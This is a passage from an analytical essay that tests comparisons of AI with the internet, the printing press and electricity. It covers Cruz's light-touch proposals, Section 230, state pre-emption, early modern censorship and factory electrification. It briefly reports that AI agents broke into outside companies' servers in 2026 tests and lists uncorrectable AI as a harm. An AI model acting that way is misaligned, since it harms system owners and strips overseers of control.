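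Kraus mentions all three, along with the Justice Department's antitrust case against Microsoft. One could add encryption, since for most of the decade the government required a licence to export software with strong encryption, fearing what foreign states and criminals would do with it. The government was willing to control a digital technology in advance when it saw a threat to national security.

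The first premise is roughly true of online speech and trade. Anyone could open a website or an online shop without asking permission, and that freedom mattered a great deal. The premise isn't true of the telephone lines, children's data or encryption.

### Web, superhighway or cyberspace

In the 1990s the internet was itself unfamiliar, and people tried to understand it through comparisons. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Maas quotes in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, points out that its popular names implied different rules. A "web" sounds like something that grew by itself and nobody could regulate. An "information superhighway" sounds like national infrastructure, with federal funding and rules. "Cyberspace" could be a new frontier outside existing law, or one more territory for the state to govern.

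Lyman's *What Should We Call the Net?* (1999) connects the superhighway metaphor with the move from a research network under the first President Bush to Clinton's plan for a national information infrastructure. The lawyers Johnson and Post argued that cyberspace was a distinct place that "needs and can create new law" of its own, and that governments might learn to defer to it. In *The path of cyberlaw*, Lessig asked whether to regulate the new space by analogy with older ones or to give up analogy and start again.

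Cohen and Blavin go further in *Gore, Gibson, and Goldsmith*, arguing that metaphors "constrained and determined" the development of internet law. "Determined" is too strong, because governments often acted against the metaphors. The superhighway metaphor implied a publicly funded network, yet the US government handed the backbone over to private firms in 1995, when the metaphor was most popular. The cyberspace metaphor implied a separate place beyond national law, yet in 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching its auctions of Nazi memorabilia.

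This history complicates Cruz's comparison, because "treat AI like the internet" can mean more than one thing. Someone who remembers the information superhighway could cite the same decade to argue for public investment in computing power for universities.

### Whether light rules produced the American lead

American firms dominate the internet outside China, so the second premise is sound, but it is harder to show that regulation was the reason. The gap between the American and EU economies is poor evidence, and Cruz himself credits part of it to shale. Measured in dollars, the EU's economy was still larger than America's in 2008, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Europe made a decisive mistake in the 1990s. Much of the later gap comes from a stronger dollar, faster American population growth and Britain's departure from the EU.

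Cruz also misdescribes what Europe did when he says that it took a "heavy-handed prior approval regulatory approach" while the internet was young. The EU's main law on online services, the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, barred member states from requiring prior approval for them. It also protected websites from liability for users' material until they knew it was illegal. As Kraus points out, most of the EU's major technology laws came long after the American firms had grown dominant.

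There are better versions of the point about Europe. Its privacy law was stricter from the 1990s on, and Kraus thinks a 2002 directive on electronic privacy may have reduced investment in online advertising companies. State telephone monopolies lasted longer in many European countries, and their per-minute charges made it expensive to be online. Kraus finds Cruz more convincing on the point that a European firm faced different rules, and often a different language, in each country. But that is an argument for having one set of rules across a continent, whether strict or light.

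China's experience counts against the third premise. The country licensed websites, censored them and blocked many foreign competitors, and it still produced Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, so large internet companies don't require light regulation. The European directive suggests that light regulation isn't sufficient either. It could still have helped, and Section 230 very probably did. A site with millions of posts a day can't check each one before it appears, so a business such as YouTube would have been much riskier without that protection. Light rules were probably one cause of America's lead, along with plentiful venture capital, strong research universities and a huge market with one main language, but nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

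### Harms that came later

Congress passed Section 230 eight years before Facebook existed. The harms people now complain about most online, such as social media's effects on teenagers and the trade in personal data, appeared or grew large well after the rules were in place. Kraus cites a 2024 survey in which 56% of teenagers who used social media said it hurt their sleep and 5% said it helped. These self-reports can't establish how much damage social media does, but they make "good on balance" less obvious for teenagers than for the economy as a whole.

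Cruz seems to agree about children. His proposed Kids Off Social Media Act would ban accounts for children under 13 and stop companies from using algorithms to promote content to anyone under 17. He and Senator Amy Klobuchar also wrote the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI.

Congress first narrowed Section 230 substantially in 2018, with a law on sex trafficking. A defender of light regulation can say that Congress was right to wait until a specific harm was clear. But the wait lasted 22 years, and by then the largest platforms had billions of users and a great deal of money to spend on lobbying.

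Congress could have kept Section 230 and also passed a general privacy law. Most people would surely choose the internet with its 1990s rules over no internet, but Congress never had to choose between those two. Whether a privacy law would have slowed growth much is unknown, and the fourth premise depends on the answer.

### Which AI harms can wait for the law

The rules of the 1990s mostly governed what people said and sold to each other over a network. If someone posted a libel or sold fake goods, the victim could sue them, and a court could order a deletion or a refund. Dealing with harm afterwards works when people notice it, can trace it to someone within reach of the law, and can undo it or compensate the victim. Only some harms from AI meet these conditions.

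| Harm | Can the law act afterwards? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's false claim about a person | Mostly | The victim can complain, and the company can filter the claim out |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | Partly | It is an ordinary crime, but the criminal is often abroad |
| Unfair refusal of a loan | Only with some rules in advance | Applicants need to know why the lender refused them |
| An agent breaking into a company's servers | Sometimes | The owner can repair the damage if someone finds it in time |
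| Theft of a dangerous model's file | Hardly at all | Nobody can recall the copies |
| A pathogen designed with AI's help | No | Compensation doesn't bring back the dead |
| AI that people can no longer correct | No | Acting afterwards assumes that people can still correct it |

Job losses from AI might come slowly enough for Congress to respond, but Congress also had time to respond to social media and didn't, so having time doesn't guarantee a response.

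For very large harms, liability also gives companies too weak an incentive to be careful, because no company can pay out more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is at most 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. If it considers only its own losses, it won't spend more than $1 billion to remove the risk. Insurance requirements could narrow the gap, but they are rules imposed before any harm occurs.

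Two differences between AI and the internet weaken the fifth premise further. A network carries what people put on it, whereas an agent of the kind that broke into outside systems in 2026 chooses its own steps. AI also improves so fast that a delay of 22 years, or even two, is much more serious.

Cruz now appears to make an exception for the worst risks. In September 2026 he was negotiating a bill with Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court. Cruz wrote that the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats. The negotiators had published no text, so the final bill may be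 weaker. But a power to block a product before release is the same as, or close to, the "prior approval" that he blames for Europe's failure.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

If Congress treated AI firms as it treated websites in 1996, it would protect them from many lawsuits over their products' output. Existing law probably doesn't do that. Section 230 covers information from "another" provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a chatbot produces a new sentence about someone, the person who typed the question and the people who wrote the training data contributed something, but the company's model put the words together.

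The outcome may therefore depend on which of Maas's two analogies a court prefers, the search engine or the producer of content. The Supreme Court could have clarified this in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 but avoided the question. During oral argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content, and that Section 230 would not protect it.

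The argument for protection may be stronger for some chatbot outputs than for others. A chatbot that quotes a restaurant review word for word, with a link, does much the same thing as a search engine. One that summarises fifty reviews is a harder case, and the argument is very weak if the summary contains an accusation that none of the reviewers made.

A company without Section 230 protection can still win in court. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong. Section 230 is also largely irrelevant when an AI agent takes actions rather than producing text. If a company's agent breaks into a server, the company could be liable under computer-crime and negligence law, and whether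 it counts as a "publisher" would matter little.

In his September 2025 opening statement (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz*), Cruz reassures critics that judges already apply consumer protection, negligence and copyright law to AI. It is reasonable to want those laws applied, but light regulation of the internet partly meant exempting platforms from some of them. Cruz is therefore defending a stricter policy than the one he holds up as a model.

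### The best case for holding back

A better defence of light regulation is that governments write bad rules for technologies they don't yet understand, and then fail to fix them. This argument doesn't depend on the internet having been a great success. *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, from the free-market think tank R Street, cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte which found that 68% of federal regulations had never been updated and 17% had been updated only once. Maas gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which set fixed thresholds for "high-performance" computers as if computers would not keep improving.

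Rules can also do harm from the day they take effect. Kraus cites a 2025 survey, commissioned by a trade association, in which 59% of small European technology firms developing AI said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of American developers. The sponsor had an interest in the result, and firms may blame regulation for delays with other causes. Still, delaying a tool that diagnoses strokes can lead to deaths, and people who compare AI with social media rarely consider such harm.

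The Deloitte figures are weaker evidence than R Street suggests, because a rule that nobody has changed may still work. Light rules can also be hard to change. Section 230 has hardly changed since 1996, and the companies that benefit from it have fought to keep it that way. The worry about outdated rules is a good reason for expiry dates and regular reviews, but not specifically for having few rules.

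Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to deal with outdated rules. Under the bill, a company could ask a federal agency to waive or modify a regulation that hindered its AI product, and would have to explain how it would reduce foreseeable risks. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would make the final decision. A waiver would last up to two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The Office would also report each year on which regulations Congress should repeal or amend. Waivers would not apply to federal statutes or state laws, and consumers would keep their right to sue.

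Cruz told the May hearing that he had modelled the sandbox on Clinton's approach. But IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the internet of the 1990s never had an explicit regulatory sandbox. The federal government mostly avoided writing new rules then, whereas the SANDBOX Act would suspend existing ones. Europe is Cruz's example of what to avoid, yet its AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes.

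Waivers are sensible for rules that assume a human driver, for instance, but others could undermine the light-touch approach itself. Kraus reports that the Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the rule that lenders must explain why they refused someone credit, since some AI models are hard to explain. Without an explanation, applicants would struggle to discover that a model had treated them unfairly, and the law could not provide a remedy afterwards. The sandbox has little bearing on catastrophic risks, because there are hardly any federal regulations on them to waive.

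### Whether Washington can overrule the states

R Street also complains about the states, where legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in the first half of 2025, a quarter of them in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois. Most bills never become law, so the count exaggerates the burden. But even a few dozen conflicting laws are expensive for a small company without a legal department. The 1990s do offer a precedent here, since the Internet Tax Freedom Act and Section 230 both pre-empted (overrode) state law.

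Federal laws overrode state law on specific points, but on other issues states often acted before Congress did. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had leaked, and by 2018 every other state had passed one too. Companies had to comply with fifty slightly different laws, but the public gained a protection that Congress had never enacted.

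Cruz wanted something much broader for AI, and in the summer of 2025 he backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. A five-year compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In December President Trump tried another route with Executive Order 14365 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

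None of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law. Its argument is strong on the executive order, since an order alone can't cancel a state's law, though the task force can ask judges to. But pressure can work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder version in May 2026, before any court had decided the suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

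Congress has been moving away from broad pre-emption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal in June from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their later FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from putting new duties on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Senate draft that Cruz was negotiating in September would still have overridden state laws. That month Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other groups in asking the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Trahan's revised November bill takes that approach, and none of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Democrats take over the House in January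 2027, which makes a return to Cruz's moratorium unlikely for now.

A federal minimum doesn't solve the problem R Street complains about, because companies would still face different laws in the stricter states. It also requires someone to decide which laws are stricter. If a state required fewer audits than Congress did but much faster incident reports, a developer could not easily tell which law it had to follow.

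## The printing press and the failure of censorship

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. People compare AI with his press to support at least three arguments, each of which needs different evidence.

Brookings' *Gutenberg’s message to the AI era* (2024) argues that nobody can control a technology once it has spread. The essay draws on a book by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission.

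The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that the disruption printing caused was worth it. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that printing had made people smarter and made the Enlightenment possible, and that AI assistants might do something similar. He acknowledged that printing had also led to about two centuries of religious conflict. Altman's remark about "a printing press moment" suggested a similar view.

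In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that more information does not automatically drive out error. His example, as Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* recounts, is the witch hunts of about 1500 to 1700, which were fueled by printed books about a satanic conspiracy. On this view, a new way of spreading information can cause unforeseen upheaval that lasts for generations.

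### Whether anyone could have controlled the press

A Brookings essay compares Gutenberg's press to open-source software, which anyone can copy and improve, and claims that every major European city had printers within half a century. It argues that AI has spread the same way, since people can download thousands of open models. It concludes that governments should oversee AI's effects and stop trying to control the technology.

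That history is wrong about both how widely the press had spread and how open its design was. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, notes that 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500. Printers kept the precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony needed to cast type as a trade secret, and the earliest known published instructions date from 1540. When one of Gutenberg's partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to take apart a press in the man's house before the heirs could get hold of it.

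Hardly anyone tried to stop presses from spreading in those first fifty years. The historians Dittmar cites found that anyone with the money and skill could become a printer, because the trade was new and fell outside the guilds' rules. So the early spread of printing is poor evidence that governments couldn't have limited it.

England later did limit printing. In 1557 Queen Mary granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, London's guild of printers and booksellers. With few exceptions only its members could print, and its officers could search workshops and seize illegal books. The Crown wanted to suppress heresy and sedition, and the guild wanted to keep out competitors, so both had a reason to enforce the rules. The Licensing Act of 1662 required approval before publication, confined nearly all printing to London, York and the two universities, and set the number of master printers at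 twenty. Printers often broke these rules, and smugglers brought in books from the Netherlands, but Bristol, one of the largest English towns, had no permanent press until 1695.

The data centres that train the most capable AI models are at least as hard to hide as a printing press, but a finished model is easier to smuggle than a book. The history of printing therefore gives some support to the claim that governments can't recall open models, but very little to the claim that they can't control the training of new ones.

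### What the censors stopped

In May 1515, two years before Martin Luther's protest against the Church, Pope Leo X banned the printing of any book anywhere without written approval from Church officials. His decree, the Fifth Lateran Council's *On printing books*, praises printing as an art perfected "with God's assistance" but complains that some printers were selling books full of errors. Outside Rome, the local inquisitor and the bishop, or an expert the bishop appointed, had to examine each book. They could not charge for their approval or delay it. A printer who disobeyed faced excommunication, a fine of a hundred ducats and a year's suspension from the trade, and officials would burn the books.

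Brookings presents this as an early attempt to regulate a technology's effects when the technology itself could not be controlled. It is an odd model for that approach, because the essay recommends audits and transparency for AI, whereas Leo wanted officials to approve every text in advance.

The decree worked badly. The Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *May 4* describes the confusion it caused outside Rome, where one inquisitor might condemn a book that another accepted. It also didn't stop Luther, whose pamphlets made him a best-selling author within a few years.

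Later the authorities switched to lists of forbidden books and authors. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) traces the first formal list to the University of Paris in 1544. Pope Paul IV issued a Roman list in 1559 that condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion; the censors listed them only because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers objected, and a papal commission replaced the list in 1564. The Church kept its Index of Forbidden Books until 1966.

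Becker and colleagues measured whether the lists worked. They counted the editions of each author's books that printers issued in each city and decade, before and after a list appeared, and compared the authors on the list with those who weren't on it. Anything that affected all authors alike, such as a war or a slump in the book trade, drops out of the comparison. After the Paris list of 1544, printing of the forbidden authors fell by more than two-thirds relative to the others. (The figure covers new editions within 500 kilometres of Paris. It doesn't show how many people still read old or smuggled copies.)

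The effect of censorship was mostly local. Some of the Paris book trade moved to Lyon and other French cities where the university's theologians couldn't enforce their list, and printers in Holland took up forbidden works. France and most of Germany never accepted the Roman Index of 1564. But censorship was hard to evade where a state enforced it seriously. Two Antwerp printers who knew the Spanish market well couldn't get past the stricter controls of the late 1550s, according to Reading Religion's *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands*.

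Censorship also changed what people wrote. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2022) collected data on scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750 and built a mathematical model of how they chose their subjects. In the model, censoring 19% of the books that departed from Church doctrine cut the share of authors who wrote such books from 51% to 24% over about two centuries. Half of the effect on scholarship, also in the model, came from talented people moving to safer topics. The published version (2023) concludes that the average scholar's output, measured on a logarithmic scale, would have been 43% higher without censorship. That number depends on the model's assumptions, since there is no uncensored Italy to compare with. But scholars in much of northern Europe overtook the Italians in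 the same period.

Censorship failed to suppress Protestantism, but it greatly reduced the printing of forbidden authors where the authorities had real power, and Italian scholarship probably suffered as a result. The phrase "censorship failed" leaves out these effects. Whether a similar record would count as success with AI depends on the harm. Removing two-thirds of fraudulent voice-cloning services would probably reduce fraud a good deal, but if a rule stopped two-thirds of the thefts of a model that can help design a pathogen, the remaining third might still be a disaster.

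Books were also easier to check than chatbot answers are, because all copies of an edition contain much the same text. A censor could read one copy and put the title on a list, but a chatbot writes a new answer for every user. *Why AI Is Not the New Printing Press* makes this point about education, arguing that students can examine a fixed text by a known author in ways that they can't examine a stream of generated answers. Regulators could hardly approve outputs one by one, as Leo X tried to do with books, so they would have to test the model itself.

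### From licensing to copyright

Parliament let the Licensing Act expire in 1695. The House of Commons gave mostly practical reasons, arguing that the act supported the Stationers' monopoly, made books more expensive and delayed shipments at the customs house. Presses soon opened in Bristol, Shrewsbury and Exeter, and by 1702 London had a daily newspaper.

England kept regulating print after it stopped requiring approval in advance, though people who favour light regulation could cite how well it did without that requirement. Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* distinguishes examining a work before publication from suppressing it afterwards, and England gave up only the first. The government went on prosecuting authors and printers for blasphemy and seditious libel. This was practical because officials could usually find a book's printer, and a pamphlet rarely did irreparable damage before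 they found him.

The Stationers lobbied for licensing to return. When that failed, they asked Parliament to protect authors' property instead. The resulting Statute of Anne, often called the first copyright law, took effect in 1710. It gave the author of a new book the sole right to print it for 14 years, and for another 14 if the author was still alive. Authors could sell this right, so booksellers gained too, but they lost the perpetual control they had claimed.

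England therefore took about 250 years from Gutenberg's invention to arrive at rules that look familiar today, and it adopted them partly because a trade guild changed its lobbying strategy. This is a reason to doubt that good rules for a new technology emerge quickly by themselves.

### Whether cities with presses did better

LeCun's argument that printing was worth the disruption depends on its benefits, and Dittmar provides some of the best evidence about them. Hardly any records of city incomes exist from this period, so he used population growth instead, reasoning that prosperous cities attracted migrants. Between 1500 and 1600, cities that had a press by 1500 grew about 20 percentage points more than comparable cities that didn't. They had not grown significantly faster in the century before.

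Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. Most early printers were Germans who had learned the trade there, or from someone who had, so cities nearby tended to get presses sooner. Before printing, distance from Mainz had no significant relation to a city's growth. Afterwards, closer cities grew faster, and the presses are the most likely reason. Dittmar used this method to estimate the growth advantage of cities with presses at 78 percentage points. Dittmar repeated the calculation with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none produced a significant effect.

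The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The standard error of the larger estimate is half the estimate, so an advantage close to zero or above 200 points would also fit the data. Among the cities with the longest records, almost all of the benefit went to ports, where merchants could use printed manuals of arithmetic and bookkeeping. Only 16 of those ports had early presses. Economists have found no effect of printing on the income or productivity of whole countries.

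City growth also leaves out most of what LeCun's argument is about, because it doesn't measure the value of science and literacy or the number of deaths. Printing was essential to the Reformation, and the religious wars that followed may have cancelled out printing's economic benefits in parts of Europe, as Dittmar suggests. During the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, parts of north-eastern Germany lost up to 30% of their people, and the output of German presses fell by roughly 80%.

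LeCun is very probably right that people alive today are better off because of printing. The people of Magdeburg, which an imperial army destroyed in 1631, had less reason to think it had made them better off. Adding up benefits over five centuries also makes sense only if society can recover from the damage. People who fear losing control of AI dispute that assumption, so the history of printing can't settle their disagreement with LeCun.

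### Printing and the witch trials

Between 1450 and 1750, European courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was far older than printing, and some theologians had described satanic conspiracies before Gutenberg, but printing gave these ideas a much wider audience. Around 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, published the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"). It argued that witches were an organised threat to Christian society and taught judges how to interrogate and convict them, using torture and hearsay where necessary.

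Sociologists have tested whether the *Malleus* helped to spread witch trials. They used records from 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, about a quarter of which held at least one trial, and estimated the odds that a city would hold its first trial in a given year. The odds were about 30% higher when printers had issued about 2.8 editions of the book in the previous ten years than when they had issued the average of 1.1. Recent trials in nearby cities and trade links with well-connected cities also raised the odds. Unusual weather, which some researchers have blamed for the trials, made no clear difference.

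The link with printing is weaker evidence than the 30% suggests. In any given year the number of recent editions is the same for every city, so it may reflect something else that was changing at the time. If the book was responsible, one would expect more trials near the places that printed it, but the data show no such pattern, perhaps because books travel. Printers may also have reissued the *Malleus* because trials made people want to buy it. Printing probably helped the persecution spread, but these data don't show that it was the main cause.

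Local government seems to have mattered a lot. Cities in the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading towns, had 82% lower odds of starting trials, while self-governing cities had almost six times the odds of other cities. The Hanseatic towns were further from the places that printed the book, which may partly explain their lower odds. Printers also published attacks on the trials, including Johann Weyer's in 1563 and Friedrich Spee's in 1631.

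Harari is right that cheap information can spread a deadly error, and nobody in 1450 could have predicted the witch trials. But knowing that one technology had unforeseen consequences doesn't settle what to do about the next. In 1998 James Dewar of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the history of printing to argue that unintended consequences would dominate the information age, and concluded that governments should leave the internet unregulated. Brookings also expects "unknown unknowns" from AI, but calls for new expert agencies to deal with them.

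There is also little reason to expect the upheaval from AI to last as long. Printing improved slowly, and ideas travelled at the speed of a horse or a ship. AI might compress a similar upheaval into a few years, which would leave less time to adapt, or it might keep causing new upheavals as it improves.

### Whether print itself caused the change

All three arguments credit or blame the press for what followed it, but historians disagree about how much it was responsible. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print transformed European thought because it produced many identical copies. Scholars in different cities could compare the same text or table, correct it in the next edition and build on it, whereas hand copying had tended to add errors. She described print as one agent of change among others, but thought other historians had badly underrated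 it.

Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were much less reliable than this. Pirates reprinted them carelessly, and copies of the same edition could differ. Even Leo X's decree on printing was printed with a mistake on its first page, which someone corrected with a pasted slip (The Morgan Library, record for *Bulla super impressione librorum*). Johns argued that people made print trustworthy over time, through the rules of the Stationers' Company, the habits of scientific societies and the reputations of particular printers.

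East Asia's history also suggests that printing technology alone wasn't enough to cause Europe's upheaval. Chinese printers used movable type in the eleventh century, and Korean printers were using metal type before Gutenberg was born, but neither country had a comparable upheaval. The cases aren't strictly parallel, because Chinese and Korean printers needed thousands of characters, which made movable type less useful. Within Europe, Dittmar and Seabold found that the amount of competition among a city's printers predicted what they printed, including how much of it was religious or about business. To check that competition was the cause, Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths, which changed the amount of competition more or less by chance.

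Eisenstein's and Johns's views are more compatible than their dispute suggests. Cheap copying made new things possible, and laws, markets and professional habits determined which of them happened. A forecast about AI based on the printing press therefore has to include a forecast about institutions, which most people who make the comparison leave out.

### Large models as cultural technologies

The strongest case for the comparison includes institutions. Farrell, Gopnik and two colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models are a new way for people to use information that others have gathered, as writing, print and libraries were, and that people should stop thinking of the models as intelligent agents. One of those colleagues, Shalizi (2025), defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind.

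Their argument starts from how language models work. A model estimates which words are likely to follow others in an enormous collection of human writing. The result is an incomplete but useful summary of that writing, which users can ask for in new forms, such as plain language or verse. Farrell and colleagues compare this summary to a market price, which condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

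This comparison is better than most because it names the shared feature that is supposed to produce the effects. Print made it cheap to copy what people had written, and large models make it cheap to summarise and rearrange it. Several expectations follow:

- Those who distribute information want to get it cheaply from those who produce it, so authors and AI companies will fight over payment, as authors and booksellers did.
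- Models are most accurate about what is common in their training data, so they may make writing and thought more uniform.
- Errors and bias will spread along with knowledge, and people will have to build institutions to limit them. Editors, peer review and libel law did this for print, and Farrell and colleagues stress that they came from long and deliberate effort.

Cheap Bibles and pamphlets also let people challenge the clergy's interpretation of scripture, much as chatbots let patients and clients question their doctors and lawyers. But early printers worked in many cities under different rulers, while a handful of companies own the most capable AI models. AI could therefore weaken the authority of professionals while giving those companies more influence over what people believe than any printer had. Farrell and colleagues also worry about this concentrated ownership.

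### A press cannot decide what to print

Harari objects to treating AI as another printing press because a press cannot decide what to print. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he describes AI as an "alien agent" and not a tool. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, quotes him as saying that AI is the first technology that can "make decisions and invent new ideas by itself", and calls this view wrong.

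Both sides are partly right, because people use the same models in different ways. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a contract still decides what to do, much as a reader of a book does, but an AI agent chooses its own steps. Harari's phrase "by itself" overstates the independence of the systems of 2026, whose goals still come from people.

Farrell and colleagues accept that future systems might be more like agents, but they treat that question as separate and hypothetical. They also argue that making models bigger won't turn them into agents. That may be true, but developers have since given models tools and trained them to complete long tasks, so the question is no longer hypothetical. In 2026, Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* still argued that people misclassify large models when they treat them as early forms of self-motivated agents. But security tests that year showed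 that a model doesn't need motives of its own to break into a company's servers.

The history of printing is of little use for understanding AI agents, because a printed book had no effect until somebody read it and acted on it. The *Malleus* harmed people only where a magistrate followed its advice, and many magistrates never did. Societies learned to live with print largely by getting better at judging texts and by holding authors, printers and officials responsible, but an AI agent can act before anyone has judged what it wrote.

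This also limits Harari's own use of the witch trials. They are evidence of what people may do when a text misleads them, so they support a warning about AI-written propaganda, but he has to argue on other grounds that a machine will pursue harmful aims.

The penalties differ in the same way. The threat of a fine or a year's suspension could make a printer stop. Such a threat can make a company more careful about the agents it runs, but it does not stop an agent that is already running.

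## Electricity and the case that change will be slow

In 2017 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, popularised the slogan "AI is the new electricity". He said that electricity had transformed farming, transport, communication and manufacturing, and that AI was now ready to transform industries in the same way. He expected the largest effects in entertainment, retail and logistics, according to insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017).

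Ng's comparison is about how widely AI will spread. Other people cite how slowly electricity spread to argue that society will have decades to adjust to AI.

### Invention, products and adoption

The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They later wrote that the word may have confused readers and that, in an ideal world, "AI as Technology" would have been a better title. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) still objects to calling AI normal.

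The essay separates invention (new methods, such as large language models) from innovation (products that use them) and adoption (the decision to use a product). With its steps written out, the argument runs:

1. AI changes society when people and organisations use it, not when a better model appears.
2. Before that happens, companies must turn models into reliable products, customers must take them up, and organisations must change how they work.
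3. Each stage has its own speed limit, which better models do little to raise.
4. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors because of such limits.
5. AI faces similar limits.
6. So its economic and social effects will take decades, and society will have time to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Narayanan gives some of the evidence in slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. He notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Self-driving cars took decades because they had to learn by driving on real roads, and their time there could expand only as fast as was safe. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now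 expect the profession to grow for decades, and apparently not because of any known skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

These are good examples of a gap between what AI can do and what it changes, but they don't show how long the gap will last. The argument relies heavily on the factories for that.

### How factories changed over to electric motors

Until late in the nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use. Turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

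Manufacturers began to use electric motors for driving machinery in about 1883, and over the next half century they tried three arrangements:

- With line shaft drive, a motor replaced the steam engine and everything else stayed the same. In 1895 one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts.
- With group drive, each department had its own motor and a short shaft. A manager could shut down one department and keep the others running. New factories used this system from the 1890s, and it remained common through the First World War.
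- With unit drive, every machine had its own motor. A few manufacturers tried this before 1900, but it became widespread only in the 1920s. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings without overhead shafts, and use cranes anywhere in the plant.

Fuel or purchased electricity made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a factory's product, so a manufacturer who cut that bill by a quarter saved less than 1% overall. The large gains came from rearranging the work. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised factories' reports that output often rose 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers.

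The table combines figures from Devine, from the economic historian Paul David's *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), and from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
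| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

For about three decades before 1919, output in American manufacturing grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Thomas Edison had opened his first power station in New York in 1882, so the big gains came about forty years later.

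### Which causes of delay apply to AI

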